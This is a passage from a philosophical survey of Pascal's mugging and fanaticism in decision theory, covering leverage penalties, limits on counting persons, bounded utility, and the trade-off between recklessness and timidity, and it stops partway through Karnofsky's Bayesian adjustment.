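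This is hard to fault as advice about strangers in alleys, but it doesn't replace the penalty. A commenter objected that the harm done by encouraging liars is limited to what can happen in the real world. Even if the policy of paying would ruin the lives of all eight billion people on Earth, and the chance that the mugger is honest is only one in 10¹⁰⁰, the expected gain from a googolplex lives is still incomparably greater. Mowshowitz gave two answers. He appealed to people in other worlds who reason as he does, which would bring astronomical numbers into the case against paying too. He also granted that, before the display, his probability that the mugger is honest is extremely low, which brings back something very like a leverage penalty.

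### The people standing nearby

Some readers of *Pascal's Muggle* wondered whether bystanders are free to believe the mugger. Bystanders can hear the offer but have no leverage, because no one is asking them for five dollars. It would be absurd if they could believe the mugger but each lost that belief when they stepped forward to help.

One commenter answered with a lottery example, adapted here with smaller numbers. A planet has a trillion people and one lottery winner, Catherine. An official comes to collect her identity card so that she can claim the prize. But pranksters dressed as officials are also stealing cards from one person in a million. There are a million pranksters and one official, so the visitor is almost certainly a prankster, and Catherine should hand over her card only if the prize is worth at least a million times as much as the card. Neighbors watching from their windows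 should reach the same conclusion. On this account, the probability is low because impostors far outnumber genuine cases, regardless of whose leverage is in question.

This seems the best way to understand the penalty, which then depends on there being a large population for the impostors to come from. The same commenter noticed that a mugger could avoid supplying one by describing a small population and a reward of 3↑↑↑3 happy years, or by offering to create 3↑↑↑3 new people. In the second case, the people who were supposed to outnumber the victim will exist only if she pays. Yudkowsky's physicist counts such future people anyway, but the counting argument was about people drawn from those who exist, so it needs an extra assumption to cover them.

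### One person, a great many years

Another commenter described a case in which the reward lasts a very long time. A man who seems ordinary announces on television that he represents the beings who are simulating our world. When they shut it down in a few months, they will give everyone who has sent him five dollars an enormous number of years of happiness, and everyone who hasn't the same number of years of pain. The viewer has to estimate how likely it is that she lives in a simulation, that its makers would want something so odd, and that this man speaks for them. These probabilities may be very small, but they don't shrink as the number of years grows. And since the viewer's own fate involves only one person, a penalty on the number of people affected doesn't weaken the threat to her.

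Yudkowsky replied that the penalty need not count people. *Pascal's Muggle* had already restated the argument in terms of causal nodes, which are the events in a diagram of everything that happens, with an arrow from each event to the events it helps cause. In any finite diagram, a randomly chosen node has at most a 100/N chance of being in a unique position to affect N others. A very long life involves only one person, but it takes up a vast number of nodes because something has to happen in every century of it. The viewer's decision comes before nearly all of those nodes, and almost no nodes are in such a position.

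We can test the leverage penalty on Bostrom's mugger, who promised Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days and was given one chance in 10¹⁶ of delivering them. If we count days instead of people, the highest probability that the penalty allows is 100/10¹⁸, which is exactly Pascal's estimate, so under this penalty alone he could keep that estimate and would still hand over his wallet. But the mugger can't raise the expected gain by promising more days, and adding a complexity penalty of only 20 bits reduces it to about a ten-thousandth of a day.

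The commenter supported the point with the example of a kidnapper who says that he has invented an immortality drug and a self-repairing spaceship powered by interstellar hydrogen, and that the universe will last another 3↑↑↑3 years. He threatens to tie his victim up in the ship for all of those years unless he gets five dollars. One reply was that the ship's yearly chance of breaking down would have to be about 1 in 3↑↑↑3, and no one could have grounds for believing in a machine that reliable. This answers the spaceship version of the threat, but someone running a simulation could avoid the problem by writing a program in which nothing wears out.

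A better reply was that if the story is true, the victim spends nearly all the moments of her life in the ship, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence for her to find herself at one of the few before it. This is Hanson's argument with moments in place of people. Another reader doubted that the argument carries over, because a person's moments are not interchangeable in the way strangers are, since she can remember earlier moments but not later ones. Someone who thinks of herself as a random person rather than a random moment has no reason to be surprised at being near the start of a long life, because every long life has a start. Counting nodes avoids this disagreement only by assuming that the random draw should be from moments, or from the events underlying them.

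Given that assumption, the reply covers duration, because it is hard to see how a year of experience could occur without a year's worth of events. But it covers only finite durations. The commenter had also raised the possibility of unlimited computing power, and Yudkowsky conceded that his calculations break down when infinities are involved.

### More value in the same moment

There is no comparable protection against threats of extremely intense suffering. In the discussion of *Tactics against antipascal mugging*, another LessWrong post, a reader pointed out that a generalized version of Hanson's principle works if the mugger threatens 3↑↑↑3 people, but not if the mugger threatens one person with suffering of intensity 3↑↑↑3.

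Moving to causal nodes helps here only on a further condition. Suppose that no node can carry more than v units of value. A mugger who says that V units are at stake is then talking about at least V/v nodes, so the probability that they depend on his victim is at most 100v/V, and the expected value is at most

(100v / V) × V = 100v

If v has no upper limit, the mugger can put as much value as he likes into a few nodes. The leverage penalty then has almost no effect, and only the complexity penalty remains. If the threat takes 100 bits to describe, the expected loss is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ × 3↑↑↑3, the kind of result the leverage penalty was meant to prevent.

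Another case from the comments on *Pascal's Muggle* shows that Hanson's count relied on such a limit from the start. A mugger says he is running a googolplex simulations of human civilization, one after another. In each, he asks someone for five dollars and promises in return to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. The commenter objected that perhaps one node in a billion has this kind of influence, so it is not rare enough for the penalty to have much effect.

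But if every refusal sends its own speck into every later simulation, and each simulation has 100 billion people, a typical person in those simulations receives about one hundred-billionth of a googolplex specks. If there is a limit to how bad a life can be, most of those specks can make almost no difference, and the average refusal does no more harm than the ruin of one simulated civilization. If there is no limit, the specks can keep adding to the same person's misery, and each refusal can do a googolplex specks' worth of harm. Yudkowsky stipulates that about ten decisions settle a person's fate, which rules out the second possibility without giving an argument against it.

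Of the other commenters on the post, one thought it impossible to make a single human life 3↑↑↑3 times better without making it longer. Another agreed that the approach fails if anyone can produce that much value without creating a comparable number of sentient beings to enjoy it. A brain of fixed size can be in only finitely many states, so one of them must be the best and one the worst, but that doesn't tell us how good or bad they are. The penalty limits expected value only if the value in each thing it counts is small enough, and no argument about the rarity of influential positions can settle whether welfare meets this condition.

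## The argument that the payoff moves to another quantity

A population cap and a leverage penalty both restrain a count, so a mugger can leave the count alone and promise more of something else. Bostrom's mugger did this when he gave all the happy days to Pascal. As a general objection to limits on persons, the argument has three premises:

1. The agent maximizes expected utility, and the utility of every outcome is a real number.
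2. She may face any probability combined with any payoff.
3. With the limit on persons in place, something other than the number of persons can still raise her utility past any figure.

It follows that she is fanatical about gains, however strict the limit on persons is. This holds even if extra people add nothing at all, as long as premise 3 is true. Premise 3 might be true because of more intense welfare, longer lives or goods that are not part of anyone's welfare. A leverage penalty that counts persons restricts premise 2 only for payoffs that consist of many people, so a version of the argument also applies to that penalty.

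### Why fanaticism and unbounded utility go together

The derivation relies on Beckstead and Thomas's proof that, given the first two premises, an agent is fanatical about gains exactly when her utility has no upper bound. If the outcome of a failed bet has utility 0, then any sure good x has utility u(x) > 0, and a chance p of a payoff y, with nothing otherwise, has expected utility p × u(y).

Without an upper bound, some payoff y always has a utility greater than u(x)/p, which makes the bet better than x. For the second half of the proof, suppose that no outcome has a utility above some ceiling B. Choose a probability p smaller than u(x)/B. For every payoff y,

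p × u(y) ≤ p × B < u(x)

so at that probability nothing is better than x, and the agent is not fanatical.

Since the payoff can be of any type, an agent can be fanatical about extra years of life but not about extra people. A cap on persons may therefore work as its supporters intended, so that no number of additional people would persuade her to take a long shot, and still leave her fanatical overall because enough extra years would.

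Fanaticism can also concern losses. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, calls an agent negatively fanatical if, for any loss and any probability above zero, she would rather suffer that loss for certain than face that probability of some sufficiently larger loss. Reversing the signs in the proof shows that an agent is negatively fanatical exactly when her utility has no lower bound.

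An agent can be fanatical about losses without being fanatical about gains. One of Russell's examples is a utility function for n happy lives,

U(n) = −2⁻ⁿ

which is −1 for an empty world, −½ for one life and −¼ for two. Each life improves the outcome, so there is no best outcome, but utility never reaches 0. Even a certainty of any number of lives is worth less than 1 unit more than the empty world, so a chance of one half or less can never beat a single life for sure.

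Suppose we extend the formula to unhappy lives by letting n go below zero. Ten miserable lives then have a utility of −2¹⁰, or −1,024, and forty have a utility of about −1.1 trillion. A one-in-a-billion risk of forty miserable lives comes to about −1,100, so this agent would accept ten miserable lives for certain to avoid it. The formula that makes her cautious about gains therefore makes her fanatical about losses. A remedy for fanaticism needs a lower limit on utility as well as an upper one, and the lower limit is harder to believe in. Beckstead and Thomas are especially skeptical of it because additional years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad.

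### What the first premise excludes

The second half of the proof fails without the requirement that utilities be real numbers. Lehmann, in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, describes a patient who can do nothing and die within weeks, or have an operation that will lead either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. He thinks she could prefer the operation without being irrational, however small its chance of success. An infinite utility for the long life would explain her preference.

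Lehmann uses the case to answer the game theorist Robert Aumann. Aumann objected that if utility were unbounded, then however poor the odds, a person should risk a long and happy life for some large enough prize. Lehmann replies that this is no objection to infinite utility, because the long life may itself have infinite utility and be the best possible outcome. In that case, nobody would risk it.

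His reply works, but it also means that having a best possible outcome no longer stops people from taking long shots. The patient will give up her remaining weeks for any chance of the long life, however remote. In the proof we had to choose a probability smaller than u(x)/B, but if B is infinitely larger than u(x), no positive real number is small enough.

Fanaticism can also arise without expected utility theory. On a rival theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, an agent can be averse to risk by giving small chances of good outcomes less weight than their probabilities. A chance p of y is then worth r(p) × u(y), where r is the agent's risk function. Beckstead and Thomas point out that r(p) is still above zero, so a large enough y makes up for the lower weight. If r(p) is p², for example, a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ has a weight of only 10⁻³⁰, and the mugger has to offer 10¹⁵ times as much to compensate.

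The premise excludes people who leave some options unranked. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) recommends that those who find fanaticism counterintuitive adopt incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism. An agent who assigns a real number to every option cannot have such preferences, because any two real numbers can be compared.

### A better life for the same people

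The capped formula V = g(n) × average welfare shows how the payoff moves. Suppose the ceiling on g is 1,000, so many people exist that g(n) is practically at the ceiling, and their average welfare is 1. The value of their world is then 1,000. A stranger offers an agent who maximizes expected V a gamble on the whole of it. With a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the same people will have an average welfare of 10²⁰, and otherwise their lives will be worth nothing. The gamble has an expected value of

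10⁻¹⁵ × 1,000 × 10²⁰ = 10⁸

or 100,000 times what she stakes, so she accepts.

The cap would still have stopped her from accepting an offer of more people at the same average welfare. But in the gamble she accepts, the cap of 1,000 multiplies both the stake and the prize, so it cancels out. She should accept whenever the probability of winning times the new average is greater than the old average. Lowering the cap to 10, or replacing V with average welfare, would not change her decision.

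The stranger doesn't have to improve everyone's life. In Asheim and Zuber's rank-discounted formula, the best-off person has the smallest weight. With β = 0.999 and a population of 10,000, that weight is about 0.000045. Suppose the utility of a life equals its welfare, the reference level c is 0, and everyone is at level 1. The total is then about 999. If the best-off person alone could rise to level 10²⁵, a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of this would have an expected value of about 450,000. The stranger can therefore make up for her small weight by naming a larger figure.

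But this calculation assumes that utility equals welfare. Asheim and Zuber's formula requires only that utility increase with lifetime welfare, so utility may rise without limit or level off below a ceiling. If it levels off, the stranger cannot make his offer as good as he likes by naming a higher welfare level.

### Several limits at once

Someone who wants to limit how persons are counted can therefore accept the equivalence but reject premise 3. She can say that other quantities should be limited too, and that several limits can together bound the total even though none would do so alone.

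Suppose that no life can have a value above M, and that the weights given to people by rank add up to 1,000. If v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on are the values of the lives and w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are their weights, then

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + … ≤ M × (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …) = 1,000M

Without the weights, n lives of value M would add up to nM, which grows without limit as people are added. If the value of a life had no maximum M, the stranger could make the same people better and better off. With both limits, utility has a ceiling and the agent is not fanatical about gains. If M is a million, a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of anything contributes at most 10⁻⁶, so she keeps the world worth 1,000. A minimum value for a life would likewise give utility a floor.

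Russell has a model with the same structure. He divides the world into a near part and a far part, such as a distant galaxy, and gives each a bounded utility function. The utility of the whole world is the sum of the two. Since both utilities are bounded, their sum is bounded too, and fanaticism is false.

This is a good reply, and the argument fails unless it shows that the list of limits is incomplete. The list could be incomplete in at least three ways.

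If the value of an outcome is the weighted sum above plus even one good that has no ceiling, a tiny chance of enough of that good will outweigh anything. Giving the extra good little importance doesn't help. If a unit of it counts for only a millionth as much as a unit of welfare, the mugger can offer a million times as many units. Beckstead and Thomas likewise observe that a theory does not automatically place a bound on value by giving priority to the badly off, or by adding equality or perfection as further respects in which an outcome can be good.

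Even if each kind of good has a ceiling, the total value may be unbounded, because there may be infinitely many kinds. To keep the total bounded, the ceilings must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, just as the values of successive lives had to. Ceilings of 1, ½, ¼ and so on have a finite sum, but with ceilings of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, enough kinds of good would take the total past any figure. How plausible it is that there are infinitely many kinds depends on how finely one divides them. If every possible species or melody counts as a separate kind, a mugger can multiply kinds as easily as he multiplied people. He must be able to provide them together, though, because goods that exclude one another could still have a bounded total.

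The ceiling on one quantity might also rise with another. Parfit's preferred view of diminishing value had a ceiling that rose with the quality of life, so it limited what additional people could add at any given quality but set no limit on the value of the two together. Suppose, for example, that the value of a world is the smaller of two numbers, its population and its average welfare. If the population is 1,000, raising average welfare above 1,000 adds nothing, and the same is true with the two quantities swapped. But a world with 10²⁰ people at an average welfare of 10²⁰ has a value of 10²⁰, so a mugger can get around both limits by raising both numbers at once. The total is bounded only if each limit is a fixed figure that doesn't rise with the other quantities.

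Opponents of the remedy might sum up their case by saying that no limit on persons can stop fanaticism short of bounding value as a whole. There are two ways to read this. It may mean that someone has to put a ceiling directly on the total, in which case it is false, because fixed limits on each contribution can produce the same result. Or it may mean that the total must have a ceiling in the end, however it comes about. This is true of any agent who satisfies the first two premises and whose utility is simply the value of the outcome. (She could also let value grow forever and bound only the utility she assigns to it.)

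The two kinds of bound lead to different rankings. Suppose that in Russell's model the near part can contribute at most 600 and the far part at most 400. If something destroys 500 units of value nearby, no improvement in the distant galaxy can make up for it. Russell also suggests adding near and far value without limit and then applying a single bounded function to the sum. A large enough gain far away can then make up for any loss nearby, but the value of a local improvement depends on how well things are going in the distant galaxy. He finds both results strange. Someone who only wanted to limit the counting of persons might not expect to have to choose between them.

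### Fanatical preferences and actual choices

Fanaticism, as defined here, is a property of an agent's preferences among gambles with stipulated odds. An agent can be fanatical without paying any actual mugger, because whether she pays also depends on what she believes.

An agent can be fanatical without ever betting on a tiny probability. In the gamble with average welfare, suppose that whenever a stranger promises to raise the average from 1 to W, the agent thinks the chance that he will do so is only 1/W². Her expected value from accepting is 1,000 × W × 1/W², or 1,000/W. For every W above 1, this is less than the 1,000 she would stake, and it falls as W grows. But she is still fanatical, because if she became certain that the chance was 10⁻¹⁵ and the prize 10²⁰, she would accept.

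In her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) describes Satan offering Pascal a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets like Earth. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, after which Satan will return with the same offer. The coin is so biased that the chance of any heads in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. Pascal adds up people's happy days without limit and accepts, which makes a billion years of agony almost certain. Kosonen notes that a bounded utility function would lead him to the same choice if its ceiling were high enough and its floor low enough.

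The same is true of the agent with a population cap of 1,000 and a limit of M on the value of each life. She refuses the stranger's 10⁻¹⁵ gamble when M is a million but accepts it when M is 10²⁰. She then loses everything with probability 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, although her utility is bounded and she is not fanatical.

For the same reason, our reactions to muggers are not very reliable evidence about fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that when stakes are very high and probabilities very low, we naturally start to worry that someone is tricking us or that we are hallucinating. They allow that without such doubts, the behavior they call reckless might be reasonable. A person who refuses to pay may have bounded utility, or she may not believe the mugger. To tell which, we have to ask what she would do if she were sure of the odds.

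## Bounding value as a whole

Separate limits on persons, intensity and duration may always leave some other good unlimited. A simpler remedy is to limit the utility of whole outcomes. The agent sets upper and lower bounds that apply whatever an outcome contains, so a mugger gains nothing by switching from large numbers of people to long lives, or to some good nobody has thought of yet.

A ceiling and a floor also keep every expected utility finite, since an average of outcomes can't lie outside their range. Agents without these limits can follow plans that are certain to lose them money, even when no one is threatening them. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine Lin, who values every extra dollar equally and is neutral about risk. A ticket for the St. Petersburg game is therefore worth more to her than any finite sum. She owns one, and a stranger in Long Beach offers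 to swap it for a ticket to a separate game with the same rules, plus $100. She spends $50 on the trip. On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's coin first landed heads on the fourth flip, so his ticket pays only $16. Her own ticket, whose result she doesn't know, is worth more to her than the $116 she would get by swapping, so she goes home with it. Any other result would also have sent her home, because every prize is finite. Her plan was therefore certain to leave her $50 worse off than staying at home.

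Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar problem arises without expected utility theory. Given any payoff x₀, a fanatical agent prefers a 1/2 chance of some much larger payoff x₁ to x₀ for certain. She also prefers a 1/4 chance of some still larger payoff x₂ to x₁ for certain, and so on. She prefers a gamble that combines all these chances to every prize it could pay.

The usual axioms of expected utility theory rule out such agents. One of them, Continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C with a small enough chance of A is worse than B. Kosonen explains that this implies a ceiling because, if A is a gamble with infinite expected utility, any chance of A also has infinite expected utility, so no mixture of A and C is worse than B.

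These arguments support a ceiling less strongly than they seem to. The Continuity argument relies on gambles with infinitely many possible prizes, and an unbounded utility function can satisfy the axiom if we consider only gambles with finitely many. The online post *Utility need not be bounded* proposes different axioms, which permit unbounded utility and admit the St. Petersburg game only as a "second-class" citizen. Russell and Isaacs object to preferences under which a gamble has a value that no outcome could have, but they say they have no objection to infinite utilities. An agent like Lehmann's patient, who thinks one good infinitely better than all others, could meet their requirement and still take long shots. Their argument therefore counts against payoffs that grow through ever larger finite values, the kind that Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's muggers offer.

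### A limit on value or a limit on utility

Wilkinson distinguishes value from utility, so a ceiling can apply to value itself or only to the utility that an agent assigns to it. A ceiling on utility alone expresses an attitude to risk. A risk-averse agent would rather save ten lives for certain than have an even chance of saving nine or eleven, and expected utility theory represents this preference by giving each extra life less utility than the one before. If the utility of extra lives diminishes fast enough, total utility has a ceiling.

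A limit on utility alone avoids implying that later lives matter less, but it requires extreme attitudes to risk. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a floor on utility requires the agent to seek risk over losses, the opposite of the caution a ceiling requires over gains. When things are bad enough, the agent must prefer a gamble between less suffering and much more suffering to a guaranteed amount in between, even if the expected amount of suffering is the same.

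Some philosophers doubt that value and utility can differ in this way. Kosonen discusses John Broome's suggestion that when we call two differences in a person's good equal, we may mean only that they count equally when we weigh them across uncertain possibilities. On that view utility measures good, so a limit on one is a limit on the other. In any case, an agent's choices do not depend on whether she calls the numbers she assigns to outcomes value or utility.

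### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas introduce their main argument with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%.

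| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.368 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like an improvement, but someone who makes all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life and almost certainly dies that night. As *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out, she could have had ten billion years with a probability above 0.99. The story involves only one life, so a population cap doesn't affect any of the trades.

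The argument leaves three options. A theory can be reckless, which is Beckstead and Thomas's word for fanatical, and rank the last gamble in the sequence above the sure thing. It can be timid, which means that for some payoff and some slight drop in its probability, no increase in the payoff is large enough to compensate. Or it can be non-transitive, so that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C. A theory that is neither timid nor non-transitive must be reckless. If a larger payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability, a finite number of slight drops will take us from certainty to any positive probability, however small, and transitivity makes the last gamble better than the sure thing. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think it fair to take the paradox as some reason to do so.

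An agent with bounded utility is timid, and we can calculate where she stops. Suppose that her utility for y years of happy life is

u(y) = y / (y + 1,000)

which has a ceiling of 1 and reaches half of it at a thousand years. She accepts the first six trades, which give her a 99.4% chance of a million years. A million years has a utility of 0.999001, so only about 0.000999 remains between it and the ceiling. The seventh trade would cut her probability by another 0.1%, which costs slightly more than that whole remainder could repay. She refuses, and she would also refuse if the devil offered 10^50,000 years at the same 99.3%.

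If the 1,000 in her formula were 10¹⁰⁰, she would stop after 103 trades with about a 90% chance of success. If it were 10^50,000, she would accept every trade in the table and almost certainly die, even though her utility is bounded.

Her refusal of the seventh trade looks timid. Beckstead and Thomas allow that our dislike of recklessness may be unreliable, because such large payoffs are hard to comprehend. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, grants that people misjudge small probabilities but thinks convictions against fanaticism grow stronger on reflection. The difficulty of comprehending large payoffs doesn't clearly favor either side, since anyone who thinks the agent should accept the seventh trade must also compare a million years with 10^50,000.

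### Timid choices at ordinary odds

Timidity is harder to defend when the agent has to reject an obvious improvement. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of activating a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. Suppose we change the mechanism so that it saves 10,000 lives, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves only 999. That seems much better. We then change it to save 100,000 lives, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives, and the mechanism saves nobody if it malfunctions.

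If the utility of saving 1,000 lives is more than 99% of the ceiling, the agent prefers the original raffle to the final one. She must therefore reject at least one of the changes, even though each multiplies the likely number of survivors by ten and risks only one life, with a probability of one in a thousand. With a higher ceiling, the same problem arises for larger numbers.

The probabilities don't have to be small. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life bring a person very close to the ceiling, and that a fair coin decides between happiness and misery:

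| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Second gamble | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The agent may choose the first gamble to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery. A floor has similar effects. In one of Kosonen's cases, one gamble brings a vast number of unhappy lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. Another brings far more unhappy lives on heads and two lollipops on tails. An agent already near her floor may choose the second of these gambles for the extra lollipop, which Kosonen finds ethically untenable.

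A bounded agent may also bet on long shots that have nothing to do with enormous payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that past generations lived equally well, although they can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the past was good. Another would give a similar benefit to a few people, and only if the conspiracy theories are true. If the past was good, the world is already so close to the ceiling that benefiting everyone might add only 10⁻¹² units of utility. If it was terrible, benefiting a few might add 10⁻³. Even if the conspiracy theories have only one chance in a million of being true, the second policy is then worth about 1,000 times as much as the first. (Her choice also depends on a past that she can't affect, as it did with Sider's ancient Egyptians.)

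### Better for no one and worse for someone

The first chapter of Kosonen's thesis shows that bounded utility, combined with an additive axiology, conflicts with Ex Ante Pareto. An additive axiology is a theory on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the lives in it. Ex Ante Pareto is the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

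Here is a small version of her case. Let W be the total welfare in the world, and let the utility of the world be W / (W + 100), which has a ceiling of 1. Alice can keep a welfare level of 100, or bet on a fair coin toss that would leave her with 250 on heads and 50 on tails. There are 99 other people, who will each have a level of 100 on heads and 0 on tails, whether or not Alice bets.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
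|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays safe | Alice 100, others 9,900 in total | Alice 100, others 0 | 0.745 |
| Alice gambles | Alice 250, others 9,900 in total | Alice 50, others 0 | 0.662 |

The gamble raises Alice's expected welfare from 100 to 150. She might be averse to risk, but even if we measure her own good with the same bounded formula, the gamble scores 0.524 and playing safe scores 0.5, so the gamble is still better for her. The theory nevertheless ranks playing safe higher, because on heads the world's value is so close to its upper limit that Alice's extra 150 units hardly count. There is some reason to improve the bleaker of two possible worlds, but only Alice's welfare is at stake, and the gamble is better for her.

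Choosing a different formula won't help, as Kosonen proves in general using a gamble that gives Alice an even chance of gaining or losing one unit of welfare. If accepting the gamble is never worse overall than leaving her alone, however much welfare other people have, then each unit added to the total must raise utility by at least as much as the one before, so utility rises without limit. If leaving her alone is never worse, then each unit taken away must reduce utility by at least as much as the one before, so utility falls without limit. If utility has both a ceiling and a floor, the gamble must therefore be better than leaving her alone at some totals and worse at others, even though the welfare of strangers has no bearing on whether the gamble is good for Alice.

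Kosonen relates this to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If expected utility theory describes both what is better for each person and what is better overall, and Ex Ante Pareto holds, then overall utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights and no limit on the number of people, that sum has no upper bound. Shrinking weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on could keep it bounded if each person's utility is bounded, but then some people would count for less than others merely because of their place on a list.

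A defender of the ceiling can reply that the additive axiology is at fault. She then has to rank outcomes differently, because merely making value a bounded function of total welfare gives the same expected utilities as before. Kosonen mentions average welfare, which is bounded if each person's welfare is bounded. In Alice's case the expected average is 50.5 if she plays safe and 51 if she gambles, so averaging ranks the gamble higher, as Alice does.

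Averaging gives this result only because the same hundred people exist however the coin lands. If the other 99 exist only on heads, the expected average is 100 when Alice plays safe and 75.75 when she gambles. Averaging then favors playing safe, which is worse for Alice and no better for anyone else. A theory that doesn't rank outcomes by their sum can therefore still conflict with Ex Ante Pareto.

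The defender could also give up the principle. Kosonen notes that the main rival way to avoid fanaticism, ignoring very small probabilities, also conflicts with the principle, so this conflict is no reason to prefer that approach to a ceiling.

### How high is the ceiling?

Suppose that each life saved counts equally up to 10¹² lives and that further lives add nothing. A chance p of saving 10¹² lives is then worth p × 10¹² lives, which is more than saving one life for certain whenever p is above 10⁻¹². An agent with this bound will therefore let someone die for a one in a hundred billion (10⁻¹¹) chance of saving 10¹² lives.

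The chance she needs also depends on what she has to give up. To risk a million lives, she needs a chance above one in a million, and to risk half of the maximum gain, she needs a chance above one half. But for something worth only a millionth of a life, a chance just above 10⁻¹⁸ is enough. A mugger can therefore always get something from her. Kosonen observes that he can't get everything, unless perhaps he keeps repeating the offer.

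Tarsney argues more broadly that anti-fanatical intuitions, taken in full generality, are incompatible with three plausible principles: preferences should not be cyclic, they should satisfy a minimal dominance principle, and any outcome can be made better or worse. An agent whose utility is bounded but can always rise or fall further can follow all three principles, but then even she can't fully satisfy the intuitions.

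Lowering the ceiling makes her less willing to take long shots but also more timid. With a ceiling of a million lives, she would no longer sacrifice one person for a chance below one in a million of saving others, however many. But she would rather save a million people for certain than have a 99.9% chance of saving all eight billion people on Earth.

A utility function that levels off gradually does better here. If saving n lives has a utility of n / (n + 1,000,000), she refuses nearly the same long shots but accepts the 99.9% chance of saving everyone. Her timid choices now occur at probabilities near one half instead of near 1. Saving a million lives already has half the maximum utility, so she prefers saving a million for certain to an even chance of saving all eight billion.

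It is hard to find a principled reason for any particular ceiling. Continuity implies that there is one but not how high it is. Physics might provide a figure, such as the 10⁸⁰ centuries of life that Yudkowsky supposed the galaxies within our reach could support. With a ceiling there, however, one century of life for certain would be worth less than a 10⁻⁷⁹ chance of filling all those galaxies. Kosonen adds that we can't be sure the universe is finite, so a theory should also be able to handle larger populations. (An agent who is unsure of the right figure has a further problem, because a high ceiling allows larger payoffs.)

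One could instead infer the ceiling on value from choices. If someone would give up one life for a chance of the best possible outcome only when that chance was above one in a million, her ceiling is a million times the value of that life. This is unobjectionable if utility merely describes her preferences. It is less satisfactory in a moral theory, because a ceiling based on her refusal of gambles with smaller chances couldn't also justify that refusal.

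A better reason for bounding value would come from the goods themselves. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of happy life have bounded value, but they cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for a classic statement of the view that they do. If a life eventually ran out of things worth doing, that would be a reason to set a limit at roughly that point. But this would limit only the value of a longer life, and bounding value as a whole in this way would require a separate argument for each of the other goods.

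## Leaving value unbounded and changing the probabilities or the choice rule

Many people can't believe in a ceiling on value, because another year of happiness or another tortured person seems to matter as much as the one before. Some of them still maximize expected utility but resist the mugger by arguing that enormous payoffs are too improbable to add much to it. Others resist by accepting that the expected utility can be arbitrarily large and choosing by a different rule.

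### Probabilities that fall faster than payoffs grow

Suppose a stranger promises a payoff with a utility of U, and the agent thinks he will deliver it with probability p(U). His offer is worth U × p(U). If p(U) is proportional to 1/U, as under a leverage penalty, the offer is worth the same however much he promises. Larger promises lose force only if p(U) falls faster than 1/U. Compare probabilities of U⁻² and U to the power −½, which is 1/√U:

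| Utility promised | Value of the offer if p = U⁻² | Value of the offer if p = 1/√U |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁶ |

With probabilities like those in the last column, the agent gives the stranger only a one-in-a-million chance of delivering 10¹² units, but the stranger can still get anything he wants by promising more.

If the probability of a payoff U falls faster than 1/U, a promise adds less and less expected value as its payoff grows, but the total across all possible payoffs can still be infinite. Suppose that for each n = 1, 2, 3, …, a payoff of 2ⁿ has a probability proportional to 1/(n × 2ⁿ). This falls faster than 1/U, but the contributions to expected value are proportional to 1, ½, ⅓, …, and their sum grows without limit. If each payoff has probability U⁻² instead, the contributions are ½, ¼, ⅛, …, which add up to 1.

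Because the condition concerns utility, it covers payoffs of every kind, including longer lives and more intense welfare, but this also makes it hard to justify. Hanson's argument that few people can decide the fates of many relies on a fact about crowds, and no similar fact links an event's probability to how much it matters. Two doctors might have the same evidence about whether a drug causes a certain kind of agony, though the first thinks this agony a billion times worse than the second does. If more extreme utilities had to have lower probabilities, the first doctor would have to think the drug less likely to cause the agony, which looks like wishful thinking.

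### Karnofsky's adjustment

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave an informal argument for discounting large promises in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He notes that a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5. A beer-rating site corrects for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66. The same method would give the restaurants 4.70 and 3.97 stars. Karnofsky argues that when we have only a rough estimate of how much good an action will do, we should similarly adjust it towards what experience leads us to expect.

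Suppose experience suggests that the values of our actions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action has value X, and the errors in such claims have a standard deviation of s. Bayes' rule then gives the action an expected value of

X / (1 + s²)

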